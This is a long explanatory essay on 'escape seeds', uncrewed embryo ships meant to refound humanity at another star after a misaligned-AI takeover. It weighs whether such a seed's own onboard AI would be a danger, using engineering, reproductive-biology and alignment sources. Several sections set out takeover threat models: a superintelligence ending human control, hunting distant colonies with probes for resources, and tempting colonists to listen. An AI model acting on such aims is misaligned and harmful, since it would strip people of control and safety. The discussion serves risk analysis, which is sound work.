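# Escape seeds that need advanced AI: can humanity flee a misaligned AI in a ship that another AI must build and run?

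## What is an escape seed, and where does the paradox come from?

An escape seed is a small interstellar payload meant to found a human population at another star if humanity loses Earth. It combines two older ideas. A space refuge is a settlement that would survive a disaster on Earth. In embryo space colonisation, an uncrewed ship carries frozen embryos, or the means to make them, and machines raise the first generation after arrival. A seed could in principle guard against any catastrophe, but a paradox arises when the catastrophe is a misaligned AI. With no adults on board, something has to build shelter, grow food, gestate the embryos and raise the children, and the obvious candidate is a very capable AI. People fleeing one AI because they could not trust it would then be entrusting their descendants to another.

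No standard paper states the whole paradox. Its parts come from interstellar engineering, reproductive biology, child development research, AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and the study of existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### What people would be fleeing

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious, or broken in the ordinary sense. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its aims line by line, so the aims it ends up pursuing may match their intention only in situations that resemble the training. While the system is weak, this is a nuisance, because people can notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off.

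The serious worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including engineering, persuasion and planning. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so a misaligned superintelligence would have both a reason to end human control and the ability to do it. AI takeover is the point at which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. People might survive a takeover, but the AI would set the conditions they lived under.

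Ordinary shelters are poorly suited to an AI takeover. People in a bunker can wait out an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, but a takeover may never end, and an AI that controls the planet can look for the bunker. This makes fleeing very far away appealing.

### Why a seed would be small and uncrewed

The human cargo weighs almost nothing. It could be frozen embryos, which clinics already store for decades, frozen sperm and eggs, or, far more speculatively, digital genomes from which machines would synthesise DNA. The seed also needs artificial wombs, which carry a fetus outside a body. Using them all the way from embryo to birth is called ectogenesis. The seed needs crops, and probably microbes too, since babies normally pick up their gut bacteria from their mothers and surroundings. It also needs a store of human knowledge, robots, and an onboard AI, the system or systems that run the seed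 during flight and after arrival.

No small payload can include every machine that a settlement will ever use. The seed would have to carry the beginnings of a self-replicating system, a set of machines that can make a working copy of itself from local raw materials. The system's doubling time is how long its industrial base takes to double in size, and its closure is the share of its own parts, energy and information that it can supply without imports. A factory on the Moon could manage with 95 per cent closure by ordering the remaining parts from Earth, but a seed can't import anything, so it must reach full closure before its spares run out.

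An escape ship needs to be light because it must travel fast, and more mass takes more energy to accelerate. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, about 17 kilometres per second, the trip would take around 75,000 years. It would take about 420 years at 1 per cent of the speed of light and about 42 at 10 per cent. A more promising planet fifty light-years away would take 5,000 years to reach at 1 per cent of the speed of light and 500 at 10 per cent.

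The energy of motion is E = ½mv², so at a tenth of light speed every kilogram holds about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. A ten-tonne seed would hold 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly what humanity uses in three days. A crewed ship of 100,000 tonnes would hold as much as humanity uses in about 75 years. The trip would take more energy than this, because engines waste energy and the ship has to stop. A rocket that brakes with its own fuel must first accelerate that fuel. If its exhaust leaves at the cruising speed, the launch mass is 2.7 times the final mass for a ship that flies past its target and 7.4 times for one that stops there.

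Crews make starships heavy. A generation ship, on which people live and die over centuries, needs farms, air and room for a whole society. A sleeper ship would carry adults in suspended animation, but nobody yet knows how to induce and reverse that state in a whole adult body. Embryos need little beyond cold and radiation shielding, and they could survive accelerations that would kill a crew.

The need for speed is another reason to keep the payload small. The launch window is the time between the arrival of AI able to build a seed and the loss of human control, and it may be short. A light ship also flies faster for the same energy, which matters if something pursues it. The head start is the lead a seed needs over a faster pursuer to reach its destination first. For example, if the seed takes 42 years and the pursuer 21, the seed must leave at least 21 years earlier. These are all reasons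 to leave the adults behind, but adults are the only people who could have done the work by hand.

### Would the AI follow?

People proposed space as a refuge from other dangers before they proposed it as a refuge from AI. Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX with Mars as a goal, and in 2012 he discussed the plan with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) gives the fullest account of their conversation. Musk explained that a Mars settlement might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk concluded that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

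Isaacson's version adds a threat to the list but does not yet say that Mars would be useless against it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* report, includes that step. In it, Hassabis says the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow humanity to Mars and destroy it there too. Musk, who had not thought of this, is speechless. In Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* article (2017), whose opening Taylor reprinted, Musk himself suggests Mars as a refuge in case AI turns on humanity, and an amused Hassabis says that AI would simply follow. Musk maintains that in some scenarios it would not.

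Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes Hassabis as recalling that Musk wanted Mars as a "backup planet" and had probably not thought much about AI at the time. This favours the first two versions over Dowd's, although Hassabis has a stake in who gets credit for the idea.

Musk still held on to the idea of a refuge. In 2023 Isaacson heard him speculate about the window for building a self-sustaining Mars colony before an AI apocalypse, and call getting to Mars "now far more pressing". In court in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Musk described SpaceX as "life insurance for life as we know it". In a December 2026 interview, carried in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said he wanted backups of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. But in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he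 said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. That fits less well with the idea of a refuge, because it would send AI into space and leave open whether people go too.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the general objection that spreading out protects a species only against disasters that strike each place separately. Suppose that each of three planets has a 10 per cent chance of destruction. If the chances are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the same event would destroy all three, the probability is still one in ten, and the extra planets give no protection. Ord holds that war, disease and tyranny are partly correlated across planets. He regards unaligned AI as almost completely correlated, along with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would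 spread and destroy everything it reached. He concludes that settling space would not be enough to eliminate existential risk.

A defender of space settlement has answered Ord in online debate. If a misaligned AI spreads as information, the transmission needs a receiver as well as a sender, and some settlements might refuse to listen. Groups have often moved away to be left alone, and a colony founded to preserve humanity would have good reason to cut contact. The defender admits that some people would break such a ban, as citizens of totalitarian states did when they listened to foreign radio, and that a superintelligence could be very good at tempting people to listen, but argues that with enough settlements, only a few would have to hold out.

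The reply is that a killer probe can reach a colony that has no receiver. An automated weapon is much easier to send across space than a human colony, so an AI that wanted the colonists dead could send one after them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether it would want to. Many misaligned AIs might have no wish to hunt down a remnant, and a distant settlement might see an attack coming and prepare. But an AI that wants every available resource, say for computing power, has a reason to take an isolated colony even if it doesn't hate the inhabitants.

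Much of this exchange concerned settlements inside the solar system, where a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. An escape seed would be far better placed for distance and far worse placed for defence, since for its first decades it would consist of machines and children. I̶n̶ ̶e̶i̶t̶h̶e̶r̶ ̶c̶a̶s̶e̶ 

the danger arrives from outside. One detail of the defender's reply points to a different danger. Among the means by which a settlement might shut out a hostile superintelligence, the defender lists an artificial superintelligence of its own.

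### From an AI that follows to an AI on board

Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, came close to naming the problem. He sorts proposals for protecting humanity by the stage of a catastrophe at which they act. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it, and Plan C is to leave records from which a later civilisation might revive humans. Plan B has three branches: making society more resilient, hiding in refuges such as bunkers and submarines, and escaping, by which Turchin means only space colonisation. Escape starts with space stations, continues to the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and ends with interstellar travel, so an escape seed belongs to the last stage of this branch.

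Turchin wants people to prepare all the plans at once, but he gives them low chances of success: 10 per cent for some version of Plan A, 1 per cent for Plan B and below 0.01 per cent for Plan C. In each case he assumes that nobody has tried another plan and that the catastrophe is otherwise certain. He offers no data for these guesses. He also grants Hassabis's point, writing that space exploration does very little against a dangerous AI that can travel via communication lines.

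Turchin discusses circularity under Plan A, which includes a proposal to build a friendly superintelligence that would foresee and stop every other catastrophe. He observes that "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk", and he sees the same problem with world government. Such an AI would also have to work on the first try, which he thinks is very unlikely.

Turchin does not apply the remark to Plan B, and for most of Plan B it would be false. A submarine refuge, he notes, poses no additional risks. A seed is different because it cannot work without the instrument in question. The argument runs as follows:

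1. An escape seed must rebuild industry and raise children unaided.
2. This takes very capable autonomous AI.
3. People flee because they cannot trust such AI.
4. So the seed carries the danger with it.

Neither distance nor radio silence avoids this conclusion. But the argument is valid only if "such AI" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. People are fleeing an AI that has taken over a planet, or soon could, while the AI they need must run mines and nurseries. If running mines and nurseries takes much less ability than taking over a planet, or different abilities, the conclusion does not follow.

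A second strand concerns the years before launch. Nobody can yet build a starship, a womb that works from embryo to birth, or a factory with full closure, and advanced AI may be what makes them possible. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports the claim by Hassabis, the head of that AI laboratory, that artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do whatever a human mind can) will let people colonise the galaxy beginning in 2030. His forecast comes without engineering grounds for the date. If the AI comes first and the ships second, nobody can leave before the danger exists, and the builders have only the launch window in which to work.

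Each step can fail for a different reason. Premise 1 describes a seed with no adults and no supplies from home, and a different design might work with less capable machines. Premise 2 depends on how much intelligence it takes to rebuild industry at another star and to raise human beings from embryos. Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter have sorted possible probes for the first of these tasks into types. The move from premise 3 to the conclusion depends on whether an AI able to do this work would itself be dangerous. Premise 3 can also be challenged from the opposite direction, because if people could build an onboard AI that they had good reason to trust, they might use it to protect Earth and have no need to flee. The second strand depends on whether construction requires advanced AI. It also depends on timing, and the astronomer Michael Garrett has argued that AI matures faster than the ability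 to settle other worlds.

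## How much intelligence does it take to rebuild industry at another star?

In principle, rebuilding industry at another star takes no intelligence. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could build a copy of itself by following instructions without understanding them. But his design assumed conditions that a real star system does not provide, and a seed needs intelligence to handle the difference. How much it needs depends on how much of that difference its makers can make up for before launch.

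### Copying without understanding

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes the simplest version of a self-replicating machine. The machine has an arm and a memory tape, and is surrounded by spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, throwing each back until it finds the one listed on the tape. It then finds the next part in the same way and joins the two, continuing until it has built a second body. Finally, it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches the new machine on.

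An old objection holds that this is impossible. To copy itself, a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's answer was to use the same instructions twice, once as a recipe and once as a text to duplicate. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write this as three steps. Let A be a copier, B a constructor, and I a set of instructions that describes A and B. With the arrow meaning "produces":

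- A + I → I (the copier duplicates the instructions without interpreting them)
- B + I → A + B (the constructor follows them and builds a new copier and constructor)
- A + B + I → A + B + I (together they produce a complete copy)

The instructions never have to describe themselves, so there is no infinite regress. A living cell uses its DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when it divides.

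Von Neumann rigorously proved that self-reproduction is possible in a more abstract model, a checkerboard of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. Each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes von Neumann's simplest self-reproducing machine as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares of instructions, which take up nearly five times as much room as the box.

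The proof shows that a self-copying machine involves no contradiction. It leaves the engineering open because it assumes the parts are supplied. Von Neumann pointed out that the choice of parts decides how hard the problem is. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It would "reproduce" easily, but nobody would learn anything from it. A seed starts from rock and starlight, and the proof doesn't cover how to turn rock into finished parts.

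### The last few per cent of the parts

Freitas and Zachary (1981), who made numerical estimates for the NASA study's lunar factory, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside help. It must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

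Suppose a factory can make everything except its ball bearings. The designers add a machine that grinds bearings, but it needs hardened steel, grinding wheels and very accurate gauges, which the factory may not be able to make either. Each machine added to fill a gap may need other things the factory can't make, and so require more machines. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. If a factory starts with N kinds of part and each requires r new ones, the total is N + Nr + Nr² + …, or N/(1 − r) when r is below 1. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in total if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9 and 100,000 if r is 0.99.

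Studies of space manufacturing before 1981 had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers nicknamed the remainder "vitamin parts": microchips, ball bearings, precision instruments and other things that are light but hard to make. Chips are the worst case. Freitas assumed that a tonne of robots could make ordinary components about 1,600 times faster, by mass, than electronics. To make the computers for his full-grown factory on schedule, he would have needed to land about 709 tonnes of robots for electronics alone, but his entire landed payload weighed 443 tonnes. He therefore planned to land far fewer and have half of them spend 267 years building more robots of the same kind before switching to electronics. This plan depends on his assumption that the same modules can do both heavy machining and chipmaking.

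Raw material has a similar steep end. For each chemical element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the process recovers. If the factory extracts every element from the same batch of soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil it needs. Of the three recipes tested, one with 84 elements, in the proportions that American industry uses, would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Another, designed around only 18 elements, would need 45. All three passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A 100-tonne copy would therefore need at most 1,400 tonnes of soil for the first nine-tenths of its material, and between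 4,500 and about 298,000 tonnes for full closure, depending on the design.

Freitas and Zachary say that if a factory cannot import the last few per cent of what it needs, engineers must match its design very closely to the local rock. But a seed's makers may not know what that rock contains. A telescope can measure a distant planet's mass and perhaps some of the gases in its air, but it cannot assay the ores. Unless another probe has gone ahead, something on board must finish the design after landing.

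### What the designers assumed about AI

NASA's summer study described a 100-tonne package that would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across in its first year on the Moon, then make its own mass in new machinery every year. Mining robots would bring in soil, and separate sections under a roof of solar cells would extract chemicals, make parts and assemble them. Freitas and Zachary estimated that a full description of the system would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

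The study assumed that the factory would have a central computer able to schedule production, oversee repairs and respond to unexpected events. But NASA's catalogue summary, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as remotely controlled and reprogrammable. Freitas and Zachary sketch a fully autonomous version, as well as versions that workers on Earth would operate directly or only supervise, and one with people living inside it. *Realization*, the part of the NASA report that plans the practical steps, recommends a first mission close to Earth so that people can intervene, and adds that the minimum size of a fully autonomous replicator is unknown. A radio signal reaches the Moon in just over a second but takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. After an AI takeover, the only mind on Earth able to answer a request for engineering advice might also be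 the one that the seed is fleeing. A seed therefore needs its AI to provide information closure, which a lunar factory could rely on Earth for.

Freitas's probe had no such help. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey of the field, the probe was the first complete self-replicating interstellar probe to receive a quantitative engineering analysis. He based it on Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed fusion-powered starship. Its 443-tonne payload, which includes nine of the thirteen kinds of robot it will eventually need, lands on a small moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years it grows into a 346,000-tonne factory, which then takes another 500 years to make one new probe. The first copy therefore takes about a thousand years, and each later copy takes 500.

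*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) rounds Freitas's figures to 500 tonnes and 500 years, and attributes the slowness largely to gathering fuel. Fuel does make up 94 per cent of the new probe's 10.7 million tonnes. But Freitas chose the 500-year periods himself and sized the machinery to fit them. He notes that if the factory grew for 1,000 years before starting on probes, it could make three every two years. An escape seed doesn't need to launch another starship, so the relevant part of his design is the factory's growth. The factory doubles in mass about every 52 years.

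Freitas's computers had to choose a moon, find ore, run a factory for centuries and handle emergencies. He started from the Daedalus computers, which already had to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", and thought his own would have to be at least ten times as complex. He then allowed for a tenfold improvement in technology and kept the Daedalus ratio of computer mass to payload, which gave 9.75 tonnes of computers. He didn't explain how their intelligence would work, and Hein and Baxter remark on the missing details. He planned the storage of the blueprints much more carefully, giving the probe six memory stores, 54 tonnes in all, each holding about nine trillion bits. Each store's 1.1 terabytes would now fit on a memory card weighing less than a gram. Storing the plan has become trivial since 1980, but his assumption about lateral thinking remains unresolved.

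Armstrong and Sandberg describe Freitas's probe as needing only "basic AI", which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. They take 500 tonnes as an upper bound on a replicator's mass because Freitas's other assumptions were conservative. For a lower bound, they cite a design for a molecular assembler weighing about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, but admit that there is no known way to engineer it. They settle on a working figure of 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms, by analogy with the smallest acorn, which weighs one gram and can grow into an oak.

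The two figures differ by a factor of about 17 million. For the smaller one, Armstrong and Sandberg explicitly assume that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that any task that can be performed can also be automated. They allow a few millennia for self-replicators and AI to arrive. That suits their question of why the sky shows no sign of older civilisations, but it doesn't help people who may have only years. The acorn is also a poor model for an escape seed, because it falls into soil, air and water of the kind its ancestors evolved in, and it makes only oaks. An escape seed would have to make pumps, airlocks and incubators out of rock that its makers had never sampled. Armstrong and Sandberg grant that the surroundings would be harsher, but reply that the replicator would have lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. This reply assumes that the replicator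 could apply that knowledge to unfamiliar rock, which is the ability in question.

### Does a seed need general intelligence?

Hein and Baxter sort interstellar probes into four types by what their AI has to do. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people defined in advance, in a star system whose main properties they already know. A Philosopher devises its own programme, forms and tests hypotheses, and makes limited use of local materials. An Ambassador handles contact with extraterrestrials. An escape seed is the fourth type, a Founder, which uses local materials on a large scale, above all to build habitats for people.

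They argue that a Founder needs at least as much general intelligence as a Philosopher, using a measure by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Leaving out the time allowed, it is:

Π = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(μ, g)

V is how well a system can expect to achieve goal g in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights ν and γ reflect how much each environment and goal counts, and the sum runs over all of them. An Explorer trained on the solar system scores close to zero in surroundings that do not resemble it. A Philosopher avoids this by learning on the spot. Hein and Baxter suggest it might be a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. A Founder, they reason, has more goals and stricter safety conditions, so its V should be at least as high as a Philosopher's. If the two face the same range of environments and goals, the Founder's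 Π is at least as high too.

The last step is only arithmetic, and the assumptions before it are doubtful. A Philosopher, by definition, has to cope with unexplored circumstances, but a seed could go to one well-surveyed system and build one type of habitat, so a Founder need not face the same range of them. Strict safety conditions show that a Founder has to be good at building, but not that it has to be good at science. Π does not distinguish between these abilities. In Hein and Baxter's illustration, a system that scores 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one that scores 0.4 on a single goal, so a high Π may come from excellence at a few things. They also assume, without much argument, that most of a Philosopher's goals are among a Founder's. This is a plausible judgement about a hard job, but the formula adds little support for it.

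They think, however, that narrow but high-performing AI could in principle handle most interstellar missions, and that artificial general intelligence becomes necessary only where individual tasks demand it, as in their example of the Founder. One of them, Hein, wrote earlier in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) that building infrastructure from local resources might be "AI-complete", meaning that only a system with human-level intelligence could do it. Hein cautioned that the label may not hold, because researchers once applied it to recognising images as well as a person does, and narrow systems then learned to do it.

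It is more informative to go through the work task by task and ask what a stored plan could cover.

| Task | A stored plan could cover | Open-ended design begins with |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and hauling | Digging, loading, driving round obstacles | Ground that behaves unlike any in the tests |
| Refining | Known processes for known minerals | An impurity that spoils the process |
| Making and assembling parts | Nearly everything, once the materials are right | A substitute for a part that local materials cannot supply |
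| Inspection and repair | Wear, and the replacement of listed parts | Faults with several interacting causes |
| Keeping a habitat alive | Control of air, pressure and temperature | Soil and microbes that must stay healthy in local conditions |

Most of the hours would go into the middle column, but a single problem in the right-hand column could end the mission. Unlike a Mars rover, a seed can't stop and wait for instructions when it meets something new, and Hein and Baxter expect complex systems to keep producing surprises that require improvisation. They think the last item in the table, engineering a community of living things and tuning it to local conditions, would challenge even human engineers.

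Makers can do some of this work before launch. Sintering, which heats powder until the grains stick together, works on many kinds of soil, whereas each high-purity metal needs its own process. A seed that relied on sintering would need less ingenuity on arrival, though Hein and Baxter note that its products might be weaker. Rehearsal would also help. Freitas suggested first running a full test of his probe in the solar system, but at his growth rates this would take about a thousand years.

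The mathematician Martin Barlow argues in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (2012) that a replicator could manage with much less than human intelligence. It would have to decide, for example, what an asteroid is made of and whether a robot can move the material to the factory. He argues that such decisions take great skill within narrow limits, but not human initiative or judgement. This is convincing for the middle column of the table. But Barlow's probes stay in radio contact with Earth, which revises their instructions, and the project can survive the failure of one factory because each early colony would send out a thousand or more probes. A seed has neither advantage, and it must also build equipment that can keep a child alive.

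A seed therefore seems to need a lot of narrow skill and a smaller amount of engineering ability, perhaps that of a good team of chemists, mechanics and biologists who can work out why a furnace keeps failing. This ability is general intelligence within one broad field. Nothing in the table requires skill at persuading or outmanoeuvring people.

### How heavy is the computer?

Hein and Baxter also estimated what such an AI would weigh. They assumed that a human-level system would need as much computing as a simulation of the human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ operations per second. They started with an existing supercomputer's performance of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per kilogram and assumed a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050. The computer would then weigh 40 tonnes. It would also need 100 tonnes of solar cells, 100 tonnes of radiators to shed its heat and 20 tonnes of other equipment,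 for a total of 260 tonnes. They expected the total to fall from hundreds of tonnes around 2050 to dozens around 2060.

This estimate is now out of date. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that came into use around 2025, weighs about 1.4 tonnes, draws about 120 kilowatts and performs up to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. These operations are low-precision, which suits AI models but not most traditional supercomputing, so the comparison with Hein and Baxter's starting point is loose. The leading AI companies run their best models on equipment of this kind, but they do not publish how much of it one copy of a model needs. DeepSeek's V3, an openly released Chinese model from December 2024, fits on a single eight-chip server weighing about 130 kilograms.

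With Hein and Baxter's allowances for power, cooling and other equipment, one such rack would make a payload of about 2.3 tonnes, less than a hundredth of their total. The rack performs only about a seventieth of the operations they thought necessary. Their main mistake was their assumption that a capable AI would have to match the brain's computing power, not their extrapolation of hardware. Current models do a great deal of engineering and scientific work with less computing power than that.

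A real seed would need more than one rack. Manufacturers build these racks for data centres on Earth, where technicians replace failed parts, but a seed's computers would have to survive decades or centuries of cosmic rays. The seed would also need enough computers to direct many robots at once. Ten racks with their support equipment would weigh about 23 tonnes, less than a quarter of the mass of NASA's 100-tonne factory package.

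However, AI chips are among the hardest things people have ever manufactured, so the part of the seed that supplies information closure would be the last to reach matter closure. Until the settlement can make chips, every processor that fails leaves it with less of the intelligence it needs to learn how. Freitas and Zachary mention designing a replicator around very simple components. That would make closure easier, but it would be difficult to run a present-day AI model on them.

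### Can robots do the physical work?

Alex Ellery, who directs a centre for self-replication research at Carleton University in Canada, is the most optimistic of the engineers working on the problem. His 2025 paper, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, describes self-replication as a near-term capability that may arrive before interstellar propulsion. His 2016 paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, presents early attempts to develop motors and electronics that could be 3D-printed from lunar materials, and concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach. But Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), a commentary on interstellar flight, describes a self-replicating probe as far beyond present capabilities.

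Part of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Motors and circuits are the right components to begin with, since a machine that could make both would be much closer to making other machines. But making components is still far from building a factory. The self-copying robots that Hein and Baxter list all assemble themselves from prefabricated modules, so they still depend on a supply of ready-made parts, as von Neumann's imagined self-replicating machine did.

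Ellery also argues that large language models suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they do not learn by sensing and moving. For starships, he prefers hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning and tie each symbol to something the machine can detect.

Robotics research only partly supports Ellery's view. In 2022 Google researchers presented SayCan, in which a language model broke a request in ordinary language into steps for a robot in a kitchen. The language model could not determine which steps were possible at that moment, so a second component, trained on the robot's skills, estimated each step's chance of success. That division of labour fits his view. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, fits it less well. It is a single model, trained on text and images from the web and on recordings of robots at work, and it turns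 camera images and an instruction directly into movements. It could handle some objects that were not in its robot training data. But the web data did not teach it new movements, and a robot improvising a repair may need movements that nobody has recorded.

Reliability is a separate problem. A robot that had a 96 per cent chance of completing each step of its job might be useful in a factory on Earth, where a person can deal with the other 4 per cent. On a seed, if nothing could correct its mistakes, the same robot would complete a 100-step job less than 2 per cent of the time. The seed would therefore need to detect and correct errors. Freitas planned for this with some 7,700 repair robots in his finished factory and a separate kind of robot to inspect the output of all the others.

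SayCan and RT-2 also worked with manufactured objects in rooms that people had arranged. Closure requires robots to turn ore into parts for more robots, which is much harder. In 2018 it was reasonable to expect that the computer would be the heaviest item on board and its intelligence the scarcest. The larger gap now is in reliable physical work, and nobody has yet demonstrated a set of machines that can build a working copy of itself from rock.

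## How much intelligence does it take to raise human beings from embryos?

A seed that had rebuilt industry would still have no people. Its onboard AI would have to thaw embryos, gestate them and raise the children until they could run the settlement themselves. Thawing embryos takes reliable equipment and very little intelligence. The later stages take more, and by the time the children can talk, the AI needs the kind of judgement that parents and teachers use.

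### Keeping embryos for centuries

Freezing is the most mature part of the plan. In liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, the chemistry that makes cells decay almost stops. The record for the longest successful storage belongs to an embryo created in 1994, from which an Ohio couple had a son on 26 July 2025. ScienceAlert reports that it had been frozen for about thirty and a half years when the mother received it in November 2024. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives 31 years and 56 days because it counts up to the birth. Of the three embryos the mother adopted, one stopped growing before the transfer and only one of the other two became a child, so a seed would need plenty of spares.

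It is unclear whether long storage adds to such losses. *Effects of vitrified cryopreservation duration on IVF and neonatal outcomes*, a large single-centre study, found that longer storage lowered embryo survival and live births but did not affect birth defects. *Storage duration of vitrified embryos does not affect pregnancy and neonatal outcomes* reached the conclusion in its title. Patients tend to use their most promising embryos first, so those stored longest may have been weaker from the start. Neither study provides much evidence about storage lasting centuries.

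Over centuries, the main threat to frozen embryos is radiation. A living cell repairs most damage to its DNA, but a frozen cell cannot, so the damage accumulates until the thaw. *Genome cryopreservation* describes experiments in which researchers exposed more than 5,000 frozen mouse embryos to gamma rays for up to five years. The highest dose was about 2 grays (units of absorbed radiation), as much as an embryo would receive in 2,000 years on Earth. The researchers found no significant effect on the embryos' survival and development, on the fertility of the resulting mice, or on mutations in their offspring. *Optimal timing for frozen-thawed embryo transfer* reports this result too, but adds that zebrafish embryos that received 1 gray had more DNA damage, more deformities and higher mortality.

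In space, frozen embryos would receive the 2 grays used in the mouse experiments in far less than two thousand years. Smithsonian Magazine puts radiation beyond Earth's magnetic field at 50 to several thousand times the level on the ground. An instrument on the Curiosity rover recorded about 0.18 gray a year on the way to Mars. At that rate, embryos would reach 2 grays in about 11 years. They would absorb about 7.5 grays on a 42-year voyage and 75 on a 420-year voyage. Cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei, which do more harm per gray than gamma rays.

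Cosmic-ray damage weakens one of the original arguments for sending embryos. *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck* (Crowl, Hunt and Hein, 2012) argued that embryos could travel much more slowly than a crew, perhaps with near-term solar sails, whereas cosmic rays would limit how long frozen adults could travel. But cosmic rays damage frozen embryos too, and a slower ship exposes them for longer. Cooling the ship further does not help, because it slows chemical reactions but does not stop cosmic rays.

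Shielding helps, but it is heavy. Semyonov (2020), in *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, estimates that complete protection from cosmic rays would take about five metres of water, and thinks that one metre would satisfy radiation safety standards. Around an embryo store 20 centimetres across, one metre of water would weigh 5.6 tonnes and five metres about 556 tonnes. The thinner shield would make up more than half the mass of a ten-tonne seed, and the thicker one would weigh over fifty times as much as the seed itself, although a larger ship could pack its fuel and machinery around the embryos instead.

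*Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells* reported in 2025 that frozen sperm-producing cells kept on the International Space Station had led to normal-looking young. But the station orbits within Earth's magnetic field, which shields it from some of the radiation found in deep space, so the result does not establish that frozen cells would survive a voyage there.

During the voyage the machine has little to decide. It must hold the temperature steady and keep its own electronics working. After arrival it would have to test samples and choose which embryos to thaw, and therefore who the first colonists would be.

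### From embryo to newborn

Artificial wombs already work for part of pregnancy in animals. In 2017 a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia placed premature lambs in bags of artificial amniotic fluid and connected their umbilical cords to a device that oxygenated their blood. The lambs' own hearts pumped the blood through it. Eight lambs lived this way for 20 to 28 days, and the team ended the longest runs only because its animal protocol didn't allow longer ones. BCNatal, a Barcelona group, reported a 21-day run in 2026. It plans to start human trials in 2027 or 2028 if it can raise the money.

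These periods have hardly lengthened since 1996, when a Tokyo team kept goat fetuses alive for three weeks. Researchers have had little reason to aim for longer, since they want to keep very premature babies alive during a few dangerous weeks.

Other researchers start with early embryos. In 2016 two teams grew human embryos in the laboratory for 13 days, just short of the 14-day legal limit in many countries. Animal embryos have developed further in the laboratory. Researchers in Israel grew mouse embryos in rotating bottles until day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days, and two Chinese teams reported in 2023 that they had grown monkey embryos to day 25.

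Doctors hope to use artificial wombs from about the 23rd week of pregnancy, roughly 147 days after fertilisation. No device covers the 134 days from day 13 until then, about half of the 266 days that a human being spends in the womb.

The legal limit explains only where the gap begins. A very young embryo can absorb oxygen from the fluid around it, but it soon grows too thick for this and needs a placenta, which it forms by burrowing into the wall of the womb. The Philadelphia device replaces the placenta by connecting to the umbilical cord, but for most of the gap the cord's vessels are too narrow for tubes and the heart is too weak to pump blood through a machine.

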